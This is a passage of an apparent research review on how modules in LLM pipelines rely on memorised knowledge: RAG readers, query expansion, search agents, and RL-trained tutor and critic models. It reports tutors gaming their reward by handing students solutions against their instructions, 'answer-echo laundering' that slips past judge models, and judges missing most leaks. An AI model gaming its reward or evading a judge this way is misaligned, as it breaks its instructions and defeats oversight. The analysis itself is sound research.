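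All these results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. They do not directly explain what happened to the 3-billion-parameter reader during reinforcement learning, but a similar shift could occur there. Once the reader handled helpful passages reliably, all eight of the system's attempts at a question with helpful passages would succeed, so that question would provide no training signal. Most of the remaining signal would come from questions with poor passages, where an attempt that used memory could score higher than one that declined to answer.

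### Opposite goals on the same questions

Researchers disagree about whether this reliance on memory is a fault. On ConFiQA, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* counts an answer as correct if it matches the false passage, while *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* counts it as correct if it matches the real world. Both papers trained Llama 3.1 8B and report success. The first paper's model followed the false passage on 92% of the simplest questions, and the second's gave the true answer, despite the false passage, to 82% of the questions it could answer from memory.

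Knowledgeable-R1, the method for resisting false passages, trains the model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. For each question, the model writes some answers with the passage and some without it. The algorithm then treats the answers written without the passage as responses to the prompt that includes it. If these answers receive higher rewards than those written with the passage, the model becomes more likely to give them even when a passage is present.

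Knowledgeable-R1 also reduces the penalty for memory-based answers that do worse than average. The size of the penalty adjusts during training, and on ConFiQA it settled within eight steps at 1% of its normal level, the lowest value allowed. The model could therefore keep answering from memory with almost no penalty.

| Share of true answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one multi-hop set | False passages | Correct passages |
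|---|---|---|
| No passage supplied | 25.9% | 27.7% |
| Passage supplied, no further training | 13.5% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary training on final answers | 26.9% | 77.6% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.9% | 75.1% |

Supplying a false passage to the untrained model roughly halved its accuracy, and training with Knowledgeable-R1 more than made up the loss. The paper reports no loss of accuracy with correct passages, which is true relative to the untrained model. But compared with ordinary training, accuracy with correct passages was 2.5 percentage points lower on this set, 1.9 points lower on another, and 0.9 points higher on a third.

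Questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong matter most to an operator who updates the corpus. On one multi-hop comparison, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69.1% of these correctly, compared with 72.2% for ordinary training. The loss is small, but the wrong memories in this test may be only weak guesses. The model could be more likely to answer from memory when a fact was true for years and has recently changed.

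### What it costs to obey the passages

A reader that never uses its memory has different problems. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that can run on a laptop, using questions about well-known people and places. The system retrieved three passages for each question, and its instructions were to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information".

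| What the reader received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The reader declined to answer in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when it had the retrieved ones. The advantage of having no passages was 9 of 147 runs and involves only 37 distinct questions. The instructions also differed, since a reader without passages cannot be told to use them. The result for irrelevant passages is much more striking, and it is the right behavior if the designer wants the reader to answer only from the passages.

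Fasolino then altered the retrieved passages by changing names or numbers or inserting a negation. Of the questions the reader had answered correctly with unaltered passages, it failed on 36% when one passage was altered, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. It failed on 0.4% when the program had found nothing to alter, so random variation explains very little of the effect.

Fasolino calls these shares the "fooled rate", but they include refusals. The reader repeated a false detail in 11% of all runs with one altered passage, 24% with two and 15% with three. It declined to answer in 35%, 46% and 63% respectively. It often did both, quoting the false detail and then saying that it lacked enough information. So corrupted passages prevented many correct answers, but the reader accepted the false claim outright less often than the fooled rate suggests.

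Models can also neglect what they know without such a strict instruction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier tests of six language models in which an irrelevant passage made the model disregard its remembered answer in over 60% of cases. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found a much smaller effect in a system that can search several times. They gave eleven models 1,186 chemistry questions, first without documents and then with up to five rounds of retrieval. Their parametric suppression rate is

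(questions answered correctly without documents but incorrectly with retrieval) / (questions answered correctly without documents).

| | Correct without documents | Correct with retrieval | Suppression rate | Suppressed answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 75.3% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 70.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 87.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
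| Average of eleven models | 37.2% | 80.9% | 6.7% | about 2.5% |

The last column follows from the first and third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest suppression rate, at 2.7%. Even for Mistral Large, retrieval spoiled a correct answer on fewer than one question in twenty while raising overall accuracy by 43 percentage points. The chemistry questions were much harder to answer from memory than Fasolino's questions about famous people and places, which probably explains why retrieval was so much more useful for them.

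Some of the suppressed answers may have been lucky guesses, which the model could get wrong on a second try even without documents. Running the questions twice without documents would show how many correct answers disappear by chance. Subtracting that share would give a better estimate of the harm from retrieval.

Astaraki and colleagues call a low suppression rate a critical safety requirement for company RAG systems. Yet the final step of their own system is meant to answer strictly from the retrieved passages, with citations. If the passages lack the answer, a module that follows this rule must withhold an answer it correctly remembers, which counts as a failure under the suppression rate. They also recommend models that depend heavily on retrieved evidence for companies whose answers must come from private documents, even though such models do worse when a document is missing. A company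 could reasonably want either a low suppression rate or strict reliance on retrieved passages, but the two conflict.

### When using memory breaks the role

Most of this disagreement disappears once the designer decides which source is authoritative. For a company's refund policy, the document is right by definition, even if it contradicts the model's memory. For general knowledge questions, passages from the open web are only evidence, and the user wants the answer most likely to be true.

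| Situation | If the corpus is authoritative | If the aim is the most likely true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is current and memory is outdated | Follow the passage | Follow the passage |
| The passage is false and memory is correct | Follow the passage | Use memory |
| The passage is irrelevant and memory is correct | Say that there is no support | Use memory |

A reader often cannot distinguish the first two situations, because in both the passage contradicts the reader's memory and the reader has no independent way to check which is right. Training it to reject false passages therefore risks making it reject updates too, and training it to accept updates makes it more likely to accept false passages. The designer has to choose which error to reduce, or give the reader more information, such as the date and origin of each passage.

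Cao and colleagues accept this. They call the choice between passage and memory "a deployment decision, not an epistemic fact", and describe the evidence-swap score as accuracy after the world changes, assuming that the corpus is authoritative. That description fits the Mount Diablo question poorly, because a mountain's location does not change. A reader might reject an absurd claim about geography and still accept that a country has a new president. Facts that have changed, like the office-holders that Lewis and colleagues used, would be a fairer test of how a reader handles updates.

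Under the instructions in their experiment, though, the reader violated its role. The instructions forbid using outside knowledge that conflicts with the passages, which the reader did when it answered yes to the swapped question. They also require the reader to say when the passages give no support, so answering when given an unrelated passage was a violation too. Fasolino's reader kept to its role in the same situation, but it lost answers that it could have given from memory. A model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 does its job when it overrides a false passage, because its designers intended it to.

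Some systems have the opposite fault and search for answers they could give from memory. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, a model trained by outcome-only reinforcement learning to use a search engine. It searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Lin and colleagues regard the searches for those questions as wasteful, and say they also expose the system to malicious text and can leak private data. Searching did help overall, since Search-R1 answered 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for a model trained without search.

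In their alternative, the model decides whether to search in a separate step before it answers. It reasons about whether it knows enough, states its decision, and then receives an instruction either to answer from memory or to search. To train this decision, they sampled several answers from memory for each question and checked how many were right. The resulting system searched much less than Search-R1 and was slightly less accurate. It also records which answers came from memory, so a designer can allow memory for some questions and still find every answer given without a retrieved passage.

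## A query writer that already states the evidence it should find

The query writer in a RAG pipeline can also draw on parametric memory, before the system has retrieved anything. A user's question is often short and may share few words with the text that answers it. Query expansion adds text to the question so that it looks more like the documents the retriever should find. In one popular method, a language model writes a passage that answers the question, and the retriever then searches for real documents that resemble this passage. If the answer is in the model's parametric memory, the passage may already state the evidence the retriever should find.

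### How an invented passage guides a search

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced a version called HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In HyDE, a language model writes N passages, d₁ to d_N, in answer to the question q. With f as the function that turns a text into its embedding, HyDE searches with the average

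v = [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1).

The retriever then returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to v.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, also applied the idea to BM25, a long-established search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Their new query is the question repeated five times, followed by one generated passage d:

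q⁺ = q q q q q d.

Without the repetition, the words of the much longer passage would swamp those of the question.

Both methods improved searches considerably. On one set of web searches from 2019, Query2doc raised BM25's ranking score from 51.2 to 66.2 out of 100. HyDE raised the score of Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings, from 44.5 to 61.3. The gains grew with the size of the language model. Query2doc reached only 52.0 with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but 69.2 with GPT-4. Larger models store more facts, though their passages are also better in other ways.

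The two papers differ in how they use the model's memory. For Gao and colleagues, the passage only has to resemble a relevant document, and it may contain false details that the embedding should filter out. Wang and colleagues explicitly rely on facts the model has memorised. When asked who killed Nicholas II of Russia, their model wrote that Bolshevik revolutionaries executed him in July 1918. They note that such a passage sometimes makes the search unnecessary.

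### How often the passage matched the evidence

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested both methods on fact-checking, where a system retrieves evidence about a claim and then judges whether the claim is true. They used three datasets with different sources of evidence: FEVER (Wikipedia), SciFact (abstracts of scientific papers) and AVeriTeC (web pages). Seven language models, most released in 2024, wrote the passages.

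In each dataset, human annotators had identified the gold evidence, the text that settles each claim. The team split every generated passage into sentences and removed near-copies of the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether any piece of gold evidence entailed any remaining sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the evidence is. A claim counted as matched if at least one sentence was entailed. The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6% (HyDE with Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact) to 83.5% (HyDE with GPT-4o-mini on FEVER).

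Recall@5 is the average share of a claim's gold evidence that appears in the first five results. In the second of these cases, the retriever's Recall@5 was 40.0% on the matched claims and 23.4% on the others. Over all claims it was 37.3%, compared with 26.8% for Contriever without expansion. Yoon and colleagues found broadly the same pattern elsewhere and concluded that expansion helped consistently only when the passage contained a sentence that the gold evidence entailed. They say the likely cause is that the models were trained on the benchmarks' sources, which they call "knowledge leakage". Knowledge leakage differs from answer leakage between modules.

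The matching test is loose. A passage passes if the evidence implies one of its sentences, so a vague sentence can pass without containing the decisive fact. A paraphrase of a true claim can also pass, because the evidence implies the claim and the filter removed only near-copies. Some matches may therefore involve no memory. To check the labels, two of the researchers read 1,000 passages about 500 AVeriTeC claims. They found all or part of the gold evidence in 50.8% of the Query2doc passages and 59.6% of the HyDE passages, close to the automatic figures of 48.1% and 62.3% for the same models on the larger set of claims. The AVeriTeC rates therefore look sound, but the researchers did not check the much higher FEVER rates this way.

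### Whether remembered claims were easier anyway

The 23.4% figure covers only the unmatched claims, while the 26.8% figure covers all claims, so the gap between them doesn't show that expansion made searches worse when the model didn't produce the evidence. Claims about famous subjects may be both easier to remember and easier to search for. If so, the unmatched claims would have scored below average even without expansion.

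A fair comparison needs the score of the unexpanded search on each group. Neither the main results nor the appendix of the paper gives it, since both divide only the expanded searches into matched and unmatched claims. The published figures do set some limits, however. Let M be the unexpanded search's recall on the matched claims and U its recall on the unmatched ones. Their weighted average must equal the overall score, so

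0.835 M + 0.165 U = 26.8.

Since U cannot be negative, M is at most 32.1. Expansion therefore raised recall on the matched claims by at least 7.9 points, however easy those claims were. Its effect on the unmatched claims could have gone either way:

| Possible recall without expansion: matched | Possible recall without expansion: unmatched | Effect of expansion: matched | Effect of expansion: unmatched |
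|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8 | 26.8 | +13.2 | −3.4 |
| 27.5 | 23.4 | +12.5 | 0 |
| 29.5 | 12.9 | +10.5 | +10.5 |

If the unmatched claims were more than about 4 points harder even without expansion, then expansion helped them too. GPT-4o-mini also fits the paper's conclusion best here. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven models scored above 26.8% even on their unmatched claims, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 30.4%. The Query2doc results support the conclusion better, since all seven models scored below plain BM25 on the unmatched FEVER claims.

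In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison on other data. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions without documents and sorted the questions into those it could answer and those it couldn't. Then they ran searches for both groups, with and without expansion. The table gives half of their results for Query2doc, as the share of relevant documents among the first 100 returned.

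| Questions and retriever | Known: no expansion | Known: change | Unknown: no expansion | Unknown: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 24.4 | +7.6 | 29.6 | +6.7 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 42.3 | +3.4 | 47.8 | −0.2 |
| MS MARCO (web searches), BM25 | 64.4 | +7.8 | 68.0 | +1.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), Contriever | 56.1 | −0.1 | 69.6 | −9.5 |

Expansion helped known questions more than unknown ones in all eight combinations of dataset and retriever. Easier searches cannot explain this, because known questions were harder to search for in six of the eight. The result supports Yoon and colleagues' interpretation, although answering a question is not quite the same as reproducing the evidence for a claim.

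The results also show that expansion can help even when the model doesn't know the answer. With BM25 on Natural Questions, the gain was nearly as large for unknown questions as for known ones. Some of the unknown questions may have been partly known, because only an exact match with the reference answer counted as knowing it. On MS MARCO, Query2doc didn't help with unknown "what" and "who" questions but still helped with unknown "how" questions. Abe and colleagues attribute this difference to invented names, which retrievers weight heavily and how-to passages seldom need.

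### Whether a remembered answer breaks the role

HyDE and Query2doc instruct their query writers to produce a passage that answers the question, so a query writer that includes a remembered fact stays within its assigned role. The system can discard the passage after the search, as the fact-checking system did, and give the next module only real documents. An auditor can then open the document behind an answer. The leaked name "Pecos County", by contrast, reached the solver with no source attached.

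A designer might still want the query writer not to use facts it learned in training, especially when the corpus changes. Suppose a country has a new president, but the query writer's training data predates the change. If it writes a passage that names the old president, the retriever ranks documents about that person higher. A reader that follows its documents faithfully could then give an outdated answer, and an evidence-swap test would show no fault in the reader. Ambiguous names cause a similar problem. Abe and colleagues found that query expansion mostly improved retrieval for the most popular meaning of a name, and helped less or did harm for rarer meanings. They also trained a model to rephrase questions instead of answering them, and it was less sensitive to the knowledge it had from training.

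The main problem with HyDE as designed is that its benchmark recall of 37.3% may be a fair estimate for claims about well-known subjects on Wikipedia, but not for claims about a company's private files or this morning's news. If the model could produce the evidence for only 20% of claims, and recall stayed at 40.0% for those claims and 23.4% for the rest, overall recall would be 26.7%, almost exactly what Contriever scored on FEVER without any expansion.

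### Search agents that start from a guess

Newer systems often leave the whole search to an agent, a language model that writes a query, reads the results and decides what to look for next. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how much such agents already know about BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Allowing four attempts makes lucky guesses more likely, but Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Glasseek* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp in a single turn without retrieval. A group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%.

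Agents also use what they know to choose their queries. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, it came from the model's own reasoning, not a retrieved document, in more than half of the queries. This resembles query expansion, with the agent guessing a candidate and then searching for support. It isn't necessarily a fault, since human researchers also start from hunches, and the model may have deduced the information from the question. It is more worrying that agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it less than a third of the time.

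The same paper then removed every supporting document from a fixed collection and let the agents search what remained.

| Correct in at least one of four attempts | No search | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure, on the grounds that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when it finds no support. The drop shows that the search results strongly affected the agents' answers, since an agent answering only from memory would have scored about the same in both columns. Some of the drop may come from misleading documents, which remained in the collection, and some from agents declining to give an answer they couldn't confirm. If the agent's role is to report only what it can support, declining is correct, as it is for a reader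 with irrelevant passages.

This result also complicates a finding that seems to show that agents don't rely on memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions for which some agents retrieved the gold evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. The paper concludes that agents almost never succeed from memory alone. However, an agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and find the evidence, which puts it in the first group. An agent that remembers the answer but finds no support may abandon it. The 2.2% is therefore not an upper bound on how often the agents already knew the answer. The paper says that it cannot separate skill at writing queries from queries informed by prior knowledge.

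### Separating search from memory

*REDSearcher* (2026) recommends measuring the gain from tools, which is the score with search minus the score without it. On BrowseComp, this gain was 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This measure penalises models that know more, because an agent cannot gain on questions it already answers correctly. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the gain was 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek, a much smaller difference.

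Another option is to choose a module that knows less. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) studies systems in which a separate model writes the final answer from the evidence that search agents collect. Without retrieval, a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of 3,869 test questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. The paper uses Qwen3-32B so that better scores would reflect better searching. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Qwen3-32B can still answer some questions without evidence.

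New questions can remove most of the answers that models remember. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp, so the new ones were probably not much harder to research. The ranking of the models also changed, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) replaces its questions as they age, and reports scores below 11% without tools and below 50% with them.

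Fresh questions also give agents less time to find the answers online. Pang and colleagues call this separate problem external leakage, in which the agent does search but finds the benchmark's own answers. In their audit of BrowseComp runs, the agent Agents-A1 reached copies of the benchmark or related material in 11.2% of its attempts. Blocking those pages lowered its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%.

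Memory can affect training as well as testing. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions had gold evidence missing from the widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1, trained only on final answers, still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, so those questions provided no training signal. The other 866 had both correct and incorrect attempts, so training probably often rewarded a remembered answer along with whatever queries the agent had happened to write.

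Adding the missing documents before training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across four training methods. When Zhao and colleagues instead left out the affected questions, the choice of corpus changed accuracy by about one point at most. The missing documents therefore caused the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how. Training without them may have rewarded the agent for answering from memory, or left it with fewer questions from which it could learn to search.

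## A tutor model that gives the student the solution

A tutor model is supposed to help a student solve a problem without giving away the solution. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, with a second language model playing the student. The two models discuss a problem, the student model writes a solution, and the tutor's reward depends on whether that solution is correct. Training changes only the tutor's weights. As with the decomposer that filled in answers for a weak solver, a stronger module can raise its reward by doing a weaker module's work.

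Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, built such a system for mathematics. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. The team chose 10,000 problems for training and 500 for testing from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Each chosen problem had a single numerical answer, and the student could solve it alone in 1% to 60% of attempts. On average, the student solved 25% of the problems alone and the tutor solved 66%.

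A conversation could last up to 16 turns. Afterwards, the student wrote eight complete solutions. The main part of the tutor's reward was s, the share of these solutions with the right answer.

### Why telling the answer pays

The student has the whole conversation in its input when it writes its solutions, so it can copy an answer that the tutor has stated. Guidance is less reliable because the student still has to do the remaining steps correctly. If the tutor states an answer to every problem and is right 66% of the time, and the student copies the answer 95% of the time (an invented figure), the student will be right on about 63% of the problems.

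When the team rewarded only the student's success, the tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points, to roughly 60%. It gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, even though its instructions prohibited revealing the answer at any point. In one printed example, the student had to add up all the values of x that satisfy an equation, and the tutor's opening message worked through every case and gave the sum.

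To discourage this, the team used another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge. It read each conversation under two sets of instructions, twice for each. One set asked whether the tutor had revealed the answer or solved key steps without involving the student. The other asked about style, such as whether the tutor did most of the talking. Apart from small adjustments for format and length, the reward was

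s − λ if any of the four verdicts was a rejection, and s otherwise.

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The final test used a judge from a different model family, Gemma 3 27B, so that a tutor could not score well just by adapting to the judge it had trained with.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
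| λ = 0 (no penalty) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered the leak rate by 64.4 points and the student's gain by only 5.3. Raising it further to 1.5 lowered the leak rate by another 19.7 points but also lowered the gain by another 9.7. A tutor trained with a penalty still did better than the untrained tutor on both measures. With λ = 0.75, the student gained more than twice as much, and leaks were about a third as common.

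The leak rate was higher at λ = 1.0 than at λ = 0.75, so it did not fall steadily as λ rose. The difference is larger than chance would explain in a sample of 500 conversations. Results probably vary a good deal between training runs, so the table does not reliably show the exact best value of λ.

The size of λ also determines whether leaking the answer can increase the reward despite the penalty. Suppose the student succeeds in all eight attempts after being told the answer, and in three of eight after honest guidance. With λ = 0.5, the leaking conversation earns 0.5 and the honest one 0.375, so leaking still earns more. With λ = 1, the leaking conversation earns 0. Because s cannot exceed 1, a conversation that the judge rejects can then never earn more than one it accepts. Leaks that persist at λ = 1 or above must have another cause, such as a judge that misses them or training that stopped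 too early.

### Testing the student on a new problem

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* still rewards a successful leak but adds a penalty meant to outweigh the reward. Two members of its team later changed the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the student discusses one problem and then attempts a variant with the same method but different numbers. Before this test, a program replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)", so the student can use only what it wrote itself.

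Non-disclosure is also a condition of earning any positive reward. A judge checks that the tutor said nothing false and did not hand over the solution. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2, however well the student does. If it passes both, the reward is based on the learning gain. With p₀ as the student's solve rate on the variant before the conversation and p₁ as its rate afterwards, the gain is

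(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if p₁ is greater than p₀, and p₁ − p₀ otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − p₀ gives the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. In one pair of problems from the data set, the student discusses the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53) and is then tested on the sum for 34,034 (50). The student alone solved the second problem in 3 of 16 attempts, so p₀ is 0.1875. The outcomes below are invented.

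| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes both checks, student then solves 9 of 16 | (0.5625 − 0.1875) / 0.8125 = 0.46 |
| Passes both checks, student then solves 2 of 16 | 0.125 − 0.1875 = −0.06 |
| Tutor hands over the solution, student then solves 16 of 16 | −0.2 |

The method also reduces positive gains when the tutor's replies or private reasoning run long, which the example leaves out.

Telling the student "53" doesn't help with the second problem. But a tutor could still dictate the factors 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 for the student to write down. Those notes would remain after the masking, and four of the five numbers are also factors of 34,034. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do something similar during development, stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. They called this "answer-echo laundering". The judge is therefore also instructed to reject conversations in which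 the student merely repeats what the tutor supplied.

To find out what each part of the design contributed, they trained tutors with 4 billion parameters and removed one part at a time.

| Training design | Learning gain on the variant | Conversations with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Testing on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% |
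| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% |

The checks halved the rate at which the tutor gave students the solution and made almost no difference to the learning gain. Without the checks, giving the solution neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, and the tutor kept doing it. Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward alone cannot separate teaching from giving the solution, because training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward.

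The 13% in the last row is misleading. In that run, 27% of the tutor's turns were empty because its private reasoning had used up the available space, and an empty turn cannot hand over the solution. The untrained model had the same problem in 70% of its turns, so its handover rate of 17% is not a reliable baseline either. It is therefore unclear whether training without the checks increased handovers or left them unchanged. Each row also comes from a single training run.

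The same settings worked less evenly across larger models. After training, the handover rate was 25% for the 9-billion-parameter tutor, 32% for the 14-billion tutor and 9% for the 27-billion tutor. Training cut the 14-billion tutor's rate from 98%. It left the 27-billion tutor's rate at 9% but raised that tutor's learning gain from 0.22 to 0.29.

This reward still misses part of good teaching. A separate test classified each of the tutor's moves. For the 27-billion-parameter model, supplying answers fell from 15.5% of moves to 2.2%, and asking the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. But the model also stopped setting the student independent work, which helps over a series of problems, whereas each training conversation covers only one.

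### Comparing the two designs

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried making non-disclosure a condition before 2026, using a reward that gave any rejected conversation a fixed −1. The tutor trained with it leaked the solution in 5.3% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points. With a weighted penalty of the same size, the tutor leaked in 18.4% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 24.7 points. The two rewards differ mainly when all the attempts at a problem leak. The weighted penalty still gives the most effective leak the highest reward, so training reinforces it, whereas the fixed penalty gives all the leaking attempts the same reward, so none gains an advantage.

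The larger change was to the test of learning. In the earlier design, giving the student the solution improves the student's score, so strictly enforcing the rule against it lowers the tutor's reward. In the later design, giving the solution has little effect on the score, so a stricter check should reduce the reward less. This is why Macina and colleagues could use one setting for every model size without searching for a suitable λ. The disadvantage is that the new test is a weak measure of teaching. Tutors that gave the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, about half the best tutor's 0.29, presumably because the student learned something from its own attempts.

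One of those tutors was the model from the 2025 work. In the new tests it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 93%. In the earlier tests, the untrained model's rate was 29.3%. The two sets of tests differed in the tutor's instructions, the length of the conversations, and what counted as a leak. The 2025 judge mainly rejected tutors that gave the full answer at once or worked through the solution alone. The rule written for the 2026 training judge also rejects a tutor that names the key method before the student has tried anything. Putting the key step into a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?", counts as stating it. The earlier training may have taught the tutor to disclose solutions in ways that the 2025 judge allowed.

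A conversation from the 2025 work makes this plausible. A student presses the square-root key on a calculator by mistake and gets 9, and the problem is to find what the squaring key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 says that the correct answer is 81, claims that it is not giving the answer away, and then praises the student for replying "81". The paper presents this as an example of good guidance. The tutor gave away an answer that was also wrong, and neither set of judge instructions included a check of the tutor's mathematics. The later design's check for false statements would reject the tutor's statement.

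### What the judges count as a leak

*EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat different groups of students fairly, defines a leak even more strictly. It counts any part of the answer and any key intermediate result that the student was meant to derive. If the question is 2 × 12, a tutor that says "20 + 4" has leaked.

Judges can also disagree widely about the same text. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026), three versions of Google's Gemini judged 480 exchanges in which a simulated student tried to extract the answer. One flagged 275 as leaks, another 41 and the third 16. In a separate comparison on 236 responses, the majority vote of three human raters identified 48 leaks. The majority vote of the three models caught only about 5 of them, but it almost never flagged a response that the human raters considered clean.

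A judge that misses so many leaks also weakens any penalty based on its verdicts. If it catches one leak in ten, a penalty of λ = 1 lowers the tutor's reward by only 0.1 per leak on average, which is less than the student usually gains from being told the answer. Collecting repeated verdicts from one model, as both training designs do, corrects for random errors but not for a definition that the model consistently applies too loosely.

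### Critics that correct a solver

A critic model has nearly the same job as a tutor. It reads a solver's attempt and writes feedback, which the solver uses to revise its work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter critic for programming problems. The solver was a fixed copy of the model the critic started from. The critic's reward was 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it could in principle maximize its reward by writing the program itself.

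The main safeguard was the line "Do NOT provide direct solutions" in the critic's instructions. For an initial round of supervised training, the critic wrote critiques with the help of hints, such as the input on which the program had failed and the correct output, and the team discarded critiques that explicitly mentioned the hints. The reward used later did not penalise the critic for disclosing solutions, and the team did not measure how often it did so.

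On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the solver passed 7.9% of problems alone, 8.4% with feedback from the untrained critic and 11.8% with feedback from the trained one. The gain from training the critic could come from better advice or from more complete solutions. The printed critiques contain no finished programs, but one gives much of a solution. The task is to decide whether a circle of numbers can satisfy a list of statements about which neighbours are equal. The critique names a suitable data structure, explains how to process each statement and describes the final check. The solver only has to turn these steps into code, so the critique would probably count as a handover under the 2026 rule for tutors.

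Still, simple leakage probably does not explain most of the improvement. The critic started as the same model as the solver, which failed over 90% of these problems, so it often had no correct solution to reveal. The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger solver, from 20.6% to 23.0%. A leak also does less harm here than in tutoring, because the solver does not need to learn anything.

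*RefCritic* (2025) also rewards its critic for correctly judging whether the original solution was right. The critic cannot earn this second reward by supplying an answer, but the reward does not discourage it from supplying one as well.

Filtering out mentions of a hint is also a limited safeguard, because it misses a critic that passes on the information without saying where it came from. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained models that could see extra information, such as the correct tool calls, and searched their messages for words like "hint" and "secret". The share of runs containing such words rose during training. A penalty reduced this share only modestly and had no noticeable effect on task performance.

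### Why one study found few leaks

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) reports much less leakage. The researchers paired thirteen openly available models as teachers and students on four kinds of problem. The student had up to ten attempts, with feedback from the teacher after each wrong one. The researchers checked for leaks on competition mathematics and language puzzles, with Gemma 4 26B as the student. A judge read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and decided whether the teacher had revealed confidential information that made the problem trivial. The judge found leaks in at most 5% of each teacher's replies.

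The teachers had not been trained on the student's score. Their only instruction was to point out the most important mistake without revealing the final answer, so no reward had reinforced giving the student the solution. That is an important difference from the tutor that leaked in 89.5% of conversations, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained tutors leaked in 93% and 98% of conversations in some of Macina and colleagues' tests. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also found that untrained models acting as teachers tended to give complete solutions where people gave targeted hints.

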